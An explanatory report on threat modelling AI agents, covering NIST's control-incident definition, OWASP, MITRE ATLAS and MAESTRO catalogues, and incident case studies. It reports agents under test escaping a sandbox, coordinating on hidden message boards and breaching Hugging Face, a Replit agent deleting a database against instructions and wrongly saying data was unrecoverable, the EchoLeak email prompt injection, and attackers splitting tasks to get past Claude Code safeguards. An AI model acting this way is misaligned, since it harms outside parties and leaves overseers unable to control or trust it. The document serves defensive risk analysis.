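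"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. According to a footnote, an action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The same goes for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. NIST and its co-authors don't argue for this exclusion at length, but they explain the distinction behind it in a second footnote. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target.

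Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents can overlap. An agent that breaks into another company's computer without direction from anyone has caused both. An unauthorised payment might be only a control incident. A prompt injection that leaks customer data would normally be only a cybersecurity incident, though it could cost the company more than either of the others.

For this reason, an organisation shouldn't measure how safe its agents are by the number of control incidents. A company could report none for a year while attackers repeatedly stole data through its agents. The deletion of the firewall logs would not count either, because a malicious insider asked for it. The analyst needs a record that includes both kinds of incident and marks the cause of each separately.

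The distinction also affects which defences seem likely to work. A filter that catches planted instructions might prevent an injection, but it can't stop an agent that forms a bad plan by itself. Clearer task limits might help with the bad plan but do nothing about an attacker who tells the agent to ignore them. Narrow permissions reduce the damage in both cases, so they are worth considering early.

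If the helpdesk agent opens a folder to everyone, investigators classifying the event must check whether any ticket, attachment or help page contained an instruction to do so. Unless the organisation has kept a copy of what the agent read, they may be unable to tell an injection from an uninstructed action. An agent could also follow a planted instruction and then take further steps that nobody requested. The footnote states only that injected actions are not the *primary* cause of a control incident, which leaves some room for judgment.

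Ordinary mistakes are also hard to classify. The definition does not require intent, so an agent that misreads a ticket and gives the wrong person access to the payroll folder may well meet it. But if the agent followed an outdated help page written by the company's own staff, one could argue that the operator directed the action. I expect companies to count such cases differently.

### Privilege risks and the procurement agent

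The three sources of harm differ in who starts the harm. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners groups risks by the weakness that lets the harm grow. Its five categories are privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. An analyst can use both classifications together, since an attacker and an agent acting unprompted may exploit the same weakness.

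The agencies illustrate privilege risks with a procurement agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to the financial systems, email and contract repositories. Someone reviews the permissions once, at launch. Over time, other agents start to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions without checking them.

An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. The tool can do little alone, but the agent accepts its output, so the attacker can use the agent's privileges. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent, now a "confused deputy", to change contracts and approve payments that an ordinary user could not. No alert goes off because the agent has permission to approve payments.

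The audit log makes the fraud harder to find. It correctly records that the procurement agent approved a payment to a supplier, and every entry carries the identity of a trusted agent, so the records look legitimate and investigators start late. The log doesn't record who caused the request. To find out, investigators would need a record that links the payment to the tool's output, and that output to whatever changed it.

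The organisation could have found most of this route in its inventory before the attack. Comparing the agent's access with its task would have shown that approving purchases doesn't require the power to rewrite contracts. The list of dependent agents would have shown how far a false approval could spread. The analyst would also have had to reconsider the tool's "low-risk" rating, which described only what the tool could do directly, not what the agent would do in response to its output.

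An agent can also gain excess access later, through leaked credentials. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a software assistant holds a powerful token for managing code repositories. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a task handover, and an attacker persuades that agent to make a private repository public. A review of the second agent's official permissions would not have revealed the problem.

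This category also includes stolen identities. Agents authenticate with keys or tokens, and the agencies warn against keys that never change or that several agents share. An attacker who steals such a key can act as the agent, and monitoring tools tuned to normal behaviour may not detect this.

### Design, behaviour, structure and accountability

Design and configuration risks exist before the agent does anything. Examples include the support-ticket agent's stored permission decisions and an outdated list of allowed commands. These risks usually let a small compromise reach further than anyone planned, so the analyst should note when the system checks each permission as well as what the permission allows.

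Behaviour risks come from what the agent does with its access. It may satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose, as in the uptime example. It may also misunderstand a vague request or combine tools in an unforeseen order. The agencies also include deception, such as an agent misrepresenting its actions to avoid being shut down.

The five-category scheme also puts prompt injection and poisoned training data under behaviour, which is its least satisfactory feature. A prompt-injected agent and an agent that games its goal can produce the same log entry, but the analyst needs to look for an attacker in the first case and change the task in the second. Analysts should therefore label every behaviour risk with its source.

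Structural risks arise from the connections between components. The agencies describe a failure that no single bug explains, in a system where separate agents plan, retrieve information and carry out actions. A small flaw makes the agents hand unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some parts fail, an agent fills a gap with invented information, and the next agent accepts it as true. The system then selects a malicious outside tool, which feeds harmful instructions back to the agents and exposes sensitive data.

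Tools add structural risks even when there is only one agent. A tool can return text that the model treats as an instruction. The agencies report that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of genuine ones. The inventory should therefore record where each tool comes from and which version the agent uses.

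Accountability risks cause harm indirectly, by making it harder to find out what happened and who must answer for it. When several agents contribute to a wrong payment, each may have behaved reasonably within its own limits, and their logs may be in different systems. Agents can also start sub-agents that the operator doesn't see, and tools may take actions that the monitoring doesn't cover. More logging only partly solves this because, as the agencies point out, long reasoning chains produce very large and repetitive logs. In the procurement case, the weak record gave the attacker more time.

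### The OWASP Top 10 as a checklist

The agencies advise analysts to build threat models with current catalogues of agent risks, such as those from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Its review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The causes and effects below summarize the account by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project.

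| Risk | Cause | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is working towards | The agent sends private data to an outsider |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools in a harmful way or order | It deletes valid records |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Credentials pass to an agent that should not have them | A minor agent performs high-risk actions |
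| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or agent is malicious or altered | Hidden behaviour runs with the agent's authority |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | An attacker gains control of its computer |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information enters the agent's memory | The agent acts on it weeks later |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents do not verify messages | An impostor can give instructions |
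| Cascading failures | Other agents accept one agent's error | A false alarm shuts down a healthy network |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People trust a confident but manipulated recommendation | A manager approves a fraudulent payment |
| Rogue agents | An agent drifts from its purpose or falls under an attacker's control | It acts on tasks of its own and may conceal them |

The list is short enough to go through in a meeting, and it helps people think of threats they would otherwise miss. An analyst using it on the procurement agent would identify the compromised tool, the excess privileges and the manager who trusts the agent's recommendation.

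Most of the entries assume an attacker. Actions that an agent takes without instruction fit mainly under the entry for rogue agents, and partly under the one for cascading failures, which can begin with an accidental fault. A team that gives each entry equal time would spend only about a tenth of the meeting on agents that go wrong without an attacker.

The numbering is also a poor guide to priority. Goal hijack comes first in the Top 10, but OWASP's scoring system has its own list of ten agent risks, ordered by experts' judgment of severity, in which tool misuse is first and the manipulation of goals and instructions is last. The second list also includes agents whose actions nobody can trace, a risk with no direct equivalent in the Top 10.

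### MITRE ATLAS and the attacker's route

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on systems that use AI. ATLAS divides attacks into tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. It also lists mitigations and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a recent phase of work with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. A filter now separates emerging techniques from mature ones, and MITRE publishes updates every month.

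MITRE's entries are narrower than OWASP's. *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, for instance, covers a malicious tool that injects instructions into an agent or causes it to call other tools. Another technique, which the security company Zenity helped contribute, covers stealing data through an agent's ordinary write access, such as by updating a customer record. This level of detail lets an analyst describe the procurement fraud as a sequence of steps and ask which would be easiest to block.

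Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and identified chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers relied. Identifying chokepoints is more useful than listing more threats because a control at a chokepoint can interrupt several attacks.

ATLAS starts from an adversary, so it is a weak guide to actions an agent takes without instruction. It also concentrates on AI as a target. ATT&CK is a better source on how attackers use AI against ordinary systems, and its October 2026 release added AI-enabled techniques. Knowing a technique doesn't always lead to a defence. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, matches attacks with defences through files, accounts and other objects. It lists the poisoned tool but has not yet connected it to any of these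 objects.

### MAESTRO and the parts of the system

MAESTRO starts from the system's architecture. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published it through the Cloud Security Alliance because older methods seemed to leave gaps. Microsoft's widely used STRIDE method sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang considers STRIDE a good start but finds little in it about unpredictable decisions or interactions between agents. Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* gives a more specific reason for the difficulty: conventional diagrams use separate symbols for processes, data stores, data flows and actors, but an agent can be all four at once.

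Huang divides an agent system into seven layers. The analyst assigns every component to a layer, considers the threats in each layer, and looks for attacks that cross between layers. The remaining steps are assessing the risks, planning mitigations and monitoring the result. The procurement agent's layers might look like this.

| Layer | Component | Threat to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Suppliers, users and dependent agents | Someone impersonates the agent |
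| 6. Security and compliance | An AI system that screens payments | An attacker evades it or takes it over |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Audit log and alerts | False data hides an attack |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers | An attacker moves from one server to others |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Harness and software libraries | A compromised component changes the agent's behaviour |
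| 2. Data operations | Contract repository | An altered contract leads to a wrong payment |
| 1. Foundation models | Language model | A hidden trigger causes harmful behaviour |

Searching for threats that cross layers is the most valuable step. In Huang's example, an attacker gets into the infrastructure (layer 4), plants false data (layer 2), and so corrupts the model's next update (layer 1). A different team may look after each layer, and each could consider the risk in its own layer acceptable.

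The layers are uneven, however. Huang lists 13 threats for the agent ecosystem and six or seven for each of the other layers, so many of the agent-specific threats are in one layer. The security layer mostly covers AI tools that do security work, so little of it applies to an organisation without such tools. Prompt injection isn't named in any of the seven lists and appears only later, in a section on conversational agents. Huang names misaligned goals as a gap in older methods, but the examples mostly involve an attacker or corrupted data.

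It isn't clear how many organisations have used the method. A year after the method was published, Leath and Huang (2026) wrote in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that companies were running agents in production without corresponding threat models. They based this on conversations with security teams, and the surveys of unknown agents make it plausible.

### Combining the catalogues

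OWASP recommends using MAESTRO alongside its own Top 10 list of risks, since MAESTRO's layers show where in a system a risk would appear. ATLAS adds the steps an attacker would take to get there. For a small deployment, the Top 10 and a good inventory are probably enough. MAESTRO takes extra work, which makes more sense when several teams own parts of the system. ATLAS is most useful to a team that already investigates attacks.

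All three catalogues cover malicious components, but under different names. An analyst who copies their entries into one register may list the compromised procurement tool three times, as a supply chain vulnerability, a poisoned tool and a compromised framework component. Counting the same threat three times would distort the scores later.

They also overlook honest error. The outdated help page that led the helpdesk agent to the wrong group involved no attacker, malicious component or rogue agent. The five categories in the joint guidance cover such errors better because they include misunderstood requests and inaccurate output. But an analyst is most likely to find outdated pages by asking the people who run the helpdesk which pages they no longer trust.

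The threat model can be a plain table. Each row gives a route to harm, the asset at stake, and an assumption that would make the threat less serious if true. Here are three possible rows for the procurement agent.

| Source of harm | Route | Asset | Assumption to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker manipulates the agent | A compromised tool sends it false requests | Supplier payments | Someone reviews the tool after every update |
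| The agent takes an uninstructed action | Under pressure to work faster, it splits a large purchase to stay below the approval limit | Spending controls | The payment system adds up related purchases |
| An attacker uses another agent | It sends hundreds of convincing false invoices | Payments and staff time | Staff confirm new bank details by telephone |

The last column needs the most attention, because a threat can look minor only because of an unchecked assumption. The organisation in the agencies' scenario assumed that permissions acceptable at launch would stay acceptable. A threat model can become outdated in the same way, so the owner should revise it whenever the agent gains a tool or permission, or another agent starts to depend on it.

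## What recorded incidents show about risk assumptions

A threat model depends on assumptions, and incidents are one of the few ways to find out which ones fail in practice. The cases in this section cover each of the three sources of harm, starting with uninstructed action.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. In ExploitGym, the test it used, an agent must find a flaw in a piece of software and exploit it. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage.

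The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal software service that they had permission to use. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither OpenAI nor an attacker had told them to do this.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's request and reached a different view. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they found the agents could already produce the answers. The agents expected the automated scorer to reject answers found by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face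 mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The scorer OpenAI was using didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the break-in didn't improve the scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An analyst who had asked beforehand what an agent could gain by attacking Hugging Face might have correctly answered "nothing", but the break-in still happened. A threat model therefore can't rule out an action just because it would be pointless.

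### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for other agents in a shared internal service | No known response |
| 26 May | Several reached the internet without permission, and some used leaked Hugging Face credentials | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and some of the internet access |
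| 27 June | They scanned the internal network | An alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy activity crashed the shared service | Responders found a takeover of the service and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | They reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed the cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
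| 19 July | They gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert started the investigation |

The leaked credentials used in May came up in an unrelated project, and OpenAI has no evidence that their use led to the July breach. But the May incident showed that agents would use strangers' credentials if they found them.

Different people at OpenAI knew about different parts of the incident. One team had seen the agents' notes in late May, and responders came across the message board again on 27 June. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the board or realise why it mattered. The response concentrated on the flaws and credentials in the affected service. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but the agents made another the day after testing resumed.

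The June events were probably already control incidents under the definition that NIST and its co-authors published in October, because the agents had taken administrator access that nobody had given them. OpenAI is slightly inconsistent about its responsibility. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

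### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face found the intrusion first, with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system, but the company didn't yet know which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

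On 19 July, an alert pointed OpenAI's staff to unusual account activity in their own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and seven since the intrusion ended. Hugging Face seems to have detected and stopped the intrusion within about three days.

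OpenAI was also somewhat lucky. The activity behind the 19 July alert targeted OpenAI's own systems and had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Without that alert, the delay could have been longer, although Hugging Face had already found one of OpenAI's server names in its evidence.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI discovered the activity itself. OpenAI (2026) stated on 21 July that its security team had found the activity internally. The California Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*) alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert started the investigation, but staff needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm the connection.

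The delay was partly because of the volume of testing. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce too much data for employees to watch every system in real time. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

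OpenAI wrongly assumed that someone would notice if a test went badly wrong. Hugging Face's response plan rested on a smaller false assumption, that staff could analyse attack logs with commercial AI models. When they tried, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own servers.

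### Harm to companies outside the test

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for several internal services. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently related to the test or a similar one. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets.

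The attack also affected customers of other companies. The agents took over an application that a customer ran on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the hack. The platform itself remained secure. OpenAI reported on 28 July that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI also found a few more accounts that agents had entered during other tests.

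The incident also harmed OpenAI, whose agents were able to read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

None of the outside organisations had agreed to take part in the test. Once the agents had internet access, the blast radius included any service whose users had accidentally published a password or token. This was easy to miss because OpenAI had designed the environment to keep the agents away from outside organisations. An analyst should therefore work out the blast radius twice, first with the isolation working and then with it broken.

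### OpenAI's lessons for threat models

OpenAI's main lesson is that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, follows a linear sequence of steps, or is limited by the attention of a few people. Agents can share discoveries, continue one another's work, and combine several weaknesses into an attack route that isn't apparent when an analyst assesses each weakness separately.

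A shared login, an internal service with internet access and some leaked tokens might each get a "low" rating in a risk register, but in July all three were part of the same attack. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A threat model that considered one agent at a time would have missed an attack involving so many agents.

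OpenAI also concludes that every security objective needs several independent controls, and that organisations have to keep testing those controls because small changes can open new gaps. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident. It was reasonable to assume that the sandbox would hold against known flaws, but the agents found new ones.

Task difficulty was another risk factor. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason. An ordinary agent can face a milder version of this problem, for example when it can't resolve a helpdesk ticket with the permissions it has. The analyst should find out whether the agent then stops and asks for help or looks for another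 way.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier. In its preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and harness of a public product. Companies that use those products therefore can't assume that their own agents would behave as the models did in July. But similar events may not be very rare in testing, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

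### The dispute over "rogue"

Many news reports said that the agents had gone rogue. Cameron (2026) attributed that description to OpenAI in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, but OpenAI's statement of 21 July doesn't use the word "rogue".

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue". The agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, although it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word if it means only that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that the model had developed malicious goals. He also points out that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

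Others object to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from the people in charge. Cris Thomas of the software security company Semgrep, quoted in Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026), argues that humans designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running despite the warnings. In its complaint, California dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

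These positions conflict less than they appear to, because an action can be uninstructed without being malicious, and an operator can still be responsible for failing to prevent it. Hobbhahn has the better argument on the narrower question of whether the agents simply did as they were told. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably out of bounds and then continued, and a few refused to take part. It is harder to say how clear the limits were because, as Forlini points out, OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents.

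"Rogue" is also a poor label for a risk register, because OWASP's category of that name includes agents under an attacker's control. A register is more useful if it records who directed the action and, separately, whether the organisation could have foreseen it.

### A deleted database

Most organisations are more likely to face an incident like the one Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent deleted the live database despite instructions to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

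Lemkin noticed quickly because he was still working on the project. The agent told him the data couldn't be restored, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

The first false assumption was that a written instruction would work as an access control. The agent could still delete the database, so the instruction could only make deletion less likely. The second was that the agent could reliably report on the damage. If Lemkin had believed its report, he might have permanently lost data that was recoverable. Reversibility depends on a restore procedure that people have tested, and an agent's report can't replace that test.

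### An email that Copilot might obey

One of the best-documented cases of prompt injection is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, documents and chats to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it by May and disclosed it in June, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The company said that no customers had been affected.

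An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files, follow the instructions, and send some of the files' contents to the outsider.

Time to detection can't be measured here because an attack may never have happened. The closest measure is the roughly four months between the researchers' report and the fix, when anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Microsoft was in the best position to look for attacks, but it also had an interest in finding none. Customers would have had difficulty noticing this kind of theft, because the employee would have asked an ordinary question and received an answer.

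The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, so one false assumption was that the filter would catch a carefully worded message. The other was that Copilot was safer than a tool that sends email or changes records, because it seemed mainly to read and summarise. The way it displayed an answer could carry data out of the company. This second assumption is more useful for an analyst to know about because it could appear in any inventory. For the helpdesk agent, an analyst would need to check whether anything it writes, including a link or an image in a ticket, can cause another program to contact an outside server.

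Copilot also put an outsider's text and confidential files in the same input. Each was there for a good reason, and reviewing the employee's permissions would not have revealed a problem.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

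Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got around the model's safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating, during which it banned the accounts and notified the victims. It didn't say when the campaign started, so it is unknown how long the activity went undetected.

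The assumption that failed for the targets was that a skilled group only has the staff to pursue a few organisations at a time. An organisation that thinks it is too unimportant for such a group may have been relying on this without realising it. Anthropic's safeguards had a different weakness, because a request that looks innocent on its own can be part of an attack.

Almost all the evidence about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which also argued that defenders need models like its own. Some security researchers complained that the company published too few technical details for others to check its account or look for the same attackers in their own systems. Anthropic did make the campaign seem less impressive by reporting that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented data, so the attackers had to check its work.

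Later cases suggest that this kind of attack is not limited to states. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices with weak passwords and no second login factor. The AI seems mostly to have increased the reach of an old method, and ordinary security measures would probably have stopped much of the attack.

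GAO's second case, from June 2026, is more worrying for defenders. Attackers built a laboratory in which several AI agents searched security research for new techniques and tested malicious code against different security products. A company that assumes its security software will keep recognising malware may have to test that assumption more often, since attackers can now test their code against the same products. GAO lists using agents for several stages of an attack as an emerging trend, but it describes the June case as testing and doesn't name any victims.

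### What incident collections can support

An analyst can't work out how often agents fail from a collection of such cases, because nobody knows how often people use agents without an incident. For example, Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials told it they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 0.8% if OpenAI had run 10,000 tests but 0.0008% if it had run 10 million, and those rates would justify very different decisions.

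The count also depends on what companies choose to disclose. California alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI said in a statement to Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that it had published detailed reports, worked constructively with the Attorney General, and was being singled out for a problem at every major AI lab. The court hasn't settled the dispute. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases only after OpenAI's became public, so a chart of incidents by month would show a rise in summer 2026 even if the agents hadn't changed.

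Companies that sell AI or security products produce much of the evidence. They sponsored the surveys of unknown agents, and GAO based its two cases on industry reporting, so neither is fully independent. Several experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key problem. The published cases also over-represent failures that someone noticed and found interesting. Agents that quietly give the wrong people access to folders probably get much less attention.

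Early reports may be wrong about the type of incident as well as its size. On 16 July, a careful analyst would have recorded the Hugging Face breach as an attacker using an agent. Five days later, the same analyst would have recorded it as an uninstructed action by an agent under test. The known extent of the breach also grew, from several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets to 41 servers and four code repositories. Analysts who keep a collection of incidents should therefore give each entry a date and a source, and check it again after a few months.

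Incidents also have no natural unit for counting. The July events could be one incident, several if each affected company counts separately, or about 700 if each participating agent does. Two collections can therefore follow sensible rules and still produce totals that are not comparable.

Incident collections are much better for finding failure modes, because one well-documented case is enough to show that an assumption can fail. For each case, the analyst can check whether their own threat model makes the same assumption. After reading the Replit case, for example, they would check whether the helpdesk agent's limits are enforced by its permissions or only stated in its instructions.

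For rates, an organisation's own records are more useful because it knows how many tasks its agents have completed. Suppose the helpdesk agent, with its 2,000 tickets a month, has never given anyone access to payroll data by mistake. A standard rule in statistics gives an approximate upper limit for the true rate, with 95% confidence, after *n* tasks without a failure:

upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

After one month, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, or about three mistakes a month. The company would need 15 months, or 30,000 tickets, without a mistake to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The rule also assumes that the tickets are similar and independent, that the agent doesn't change, and that someone would notice every mistake, which is the hardest assumption to defend after July 2026.

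## Scoring the risk and deciding whether to deploy

A company needs more than a failure rate per ticket to decide whether to run the agent. Published scoring methods can help, but the analyst first has to account for how many steps the agent takes and how often it repeats the task.

### Why scoring one output at a time misleads

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, and one step's success doesn't affect another's. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is:

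P(no errors) = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step task finishes without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). A reviewer who checked each step separately would still find 99% of them correct. For 99% of tasks to finish without an error, each step could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

The same reasoning applies to harm. An exposure is any occasion on which harm could occur, such as reading an email from a stranger. If each exposure has a probability *q* of causing harm, then over *n* exposures:

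P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each exposure has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm over 100 exposures is about 63%. If the helpdesk agent wrongly opens payroll data once in 10,000 tickets, the chance of at least one such mistake is 18% in a month of 2,000 tickets and 91% over a year at that rate.

Both formulas assume that failures are independent and equally likely each time. Agent failures often don't meet these assumptions, so the true risk can be lower or higher than calculated.

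Error recovery lowers the chance that a long task fails. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step notices and fixes four out of five errors before they matter, its effective error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and it completes a 50-step task about 90% of the time. But recovery only works for steps that someone can undo. If an agent emails the payroll file to a stranger, it can't get the file back even if it notices the mistake.

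For a given risk per ticket, correlated failures make harm less frequent but more extensive when it occurs. Suppose the 1% risk comes entirely from one help page, which has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the agent uses that page for all 100 tickets. The chance of at least one harm is then 1%, compared with 63% if the tickets failed independently, but if the page is wrong, all 100 tickets go wrong. The expected number of harms is one in both cases. A company that can cope with an occasional wrong permission may not cope with 100 on the same day.

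Errors can also spread within one task. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and later orders far too much or too little stock. Each later step may be correct given the false figure, so checking those steps separately would not reveal the problem.

Attackers adapt, so a constant *q* is unrealistic. Someone whose first 20 attempts fail learns what the defences block, and can repeat an attempt that works. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, 100 attempts give more than a 99% chance of at least one success. A test may therefore underestimate the success rate of an attacker who tries harder than the testers did. For this reason, analysts should estimate ordinary errors and attacks separately.

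### AIVSS: scoring a vulnerability

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. AIVSS is based on the premise that an agent's abilities can make an existing flaw more dangerous. Huang (2026) announced the latest version, 0.8, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

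The assessor rates the flaw with CVSS version 4.0 and then scores each of ten properties of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full).

| Property | What earns a score of 1 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in production or critical systems without human sign-off |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems |
| Language | Ordinary text directly drives its planning and tool use |
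| Context | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Its actions vary widely and the guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action |
| Persistence | It keeps long-term memory between sessions |
| Identity | It can take on other roles while running |
| Multi-agent | It coordinates with other agents in complex ways |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

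The formula is:

AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

C is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten property scores. T is 1 if attackers exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones. T defaults to 0.97 and M to 1 unless the assessor has evidence for another value. Scores of at least 4.0 are medium, at least 7.0 high, and at least 9.0 critical.

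In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9 and the agent's properties add up to 7.5:

6.9 + (3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97) ≈ 9.2

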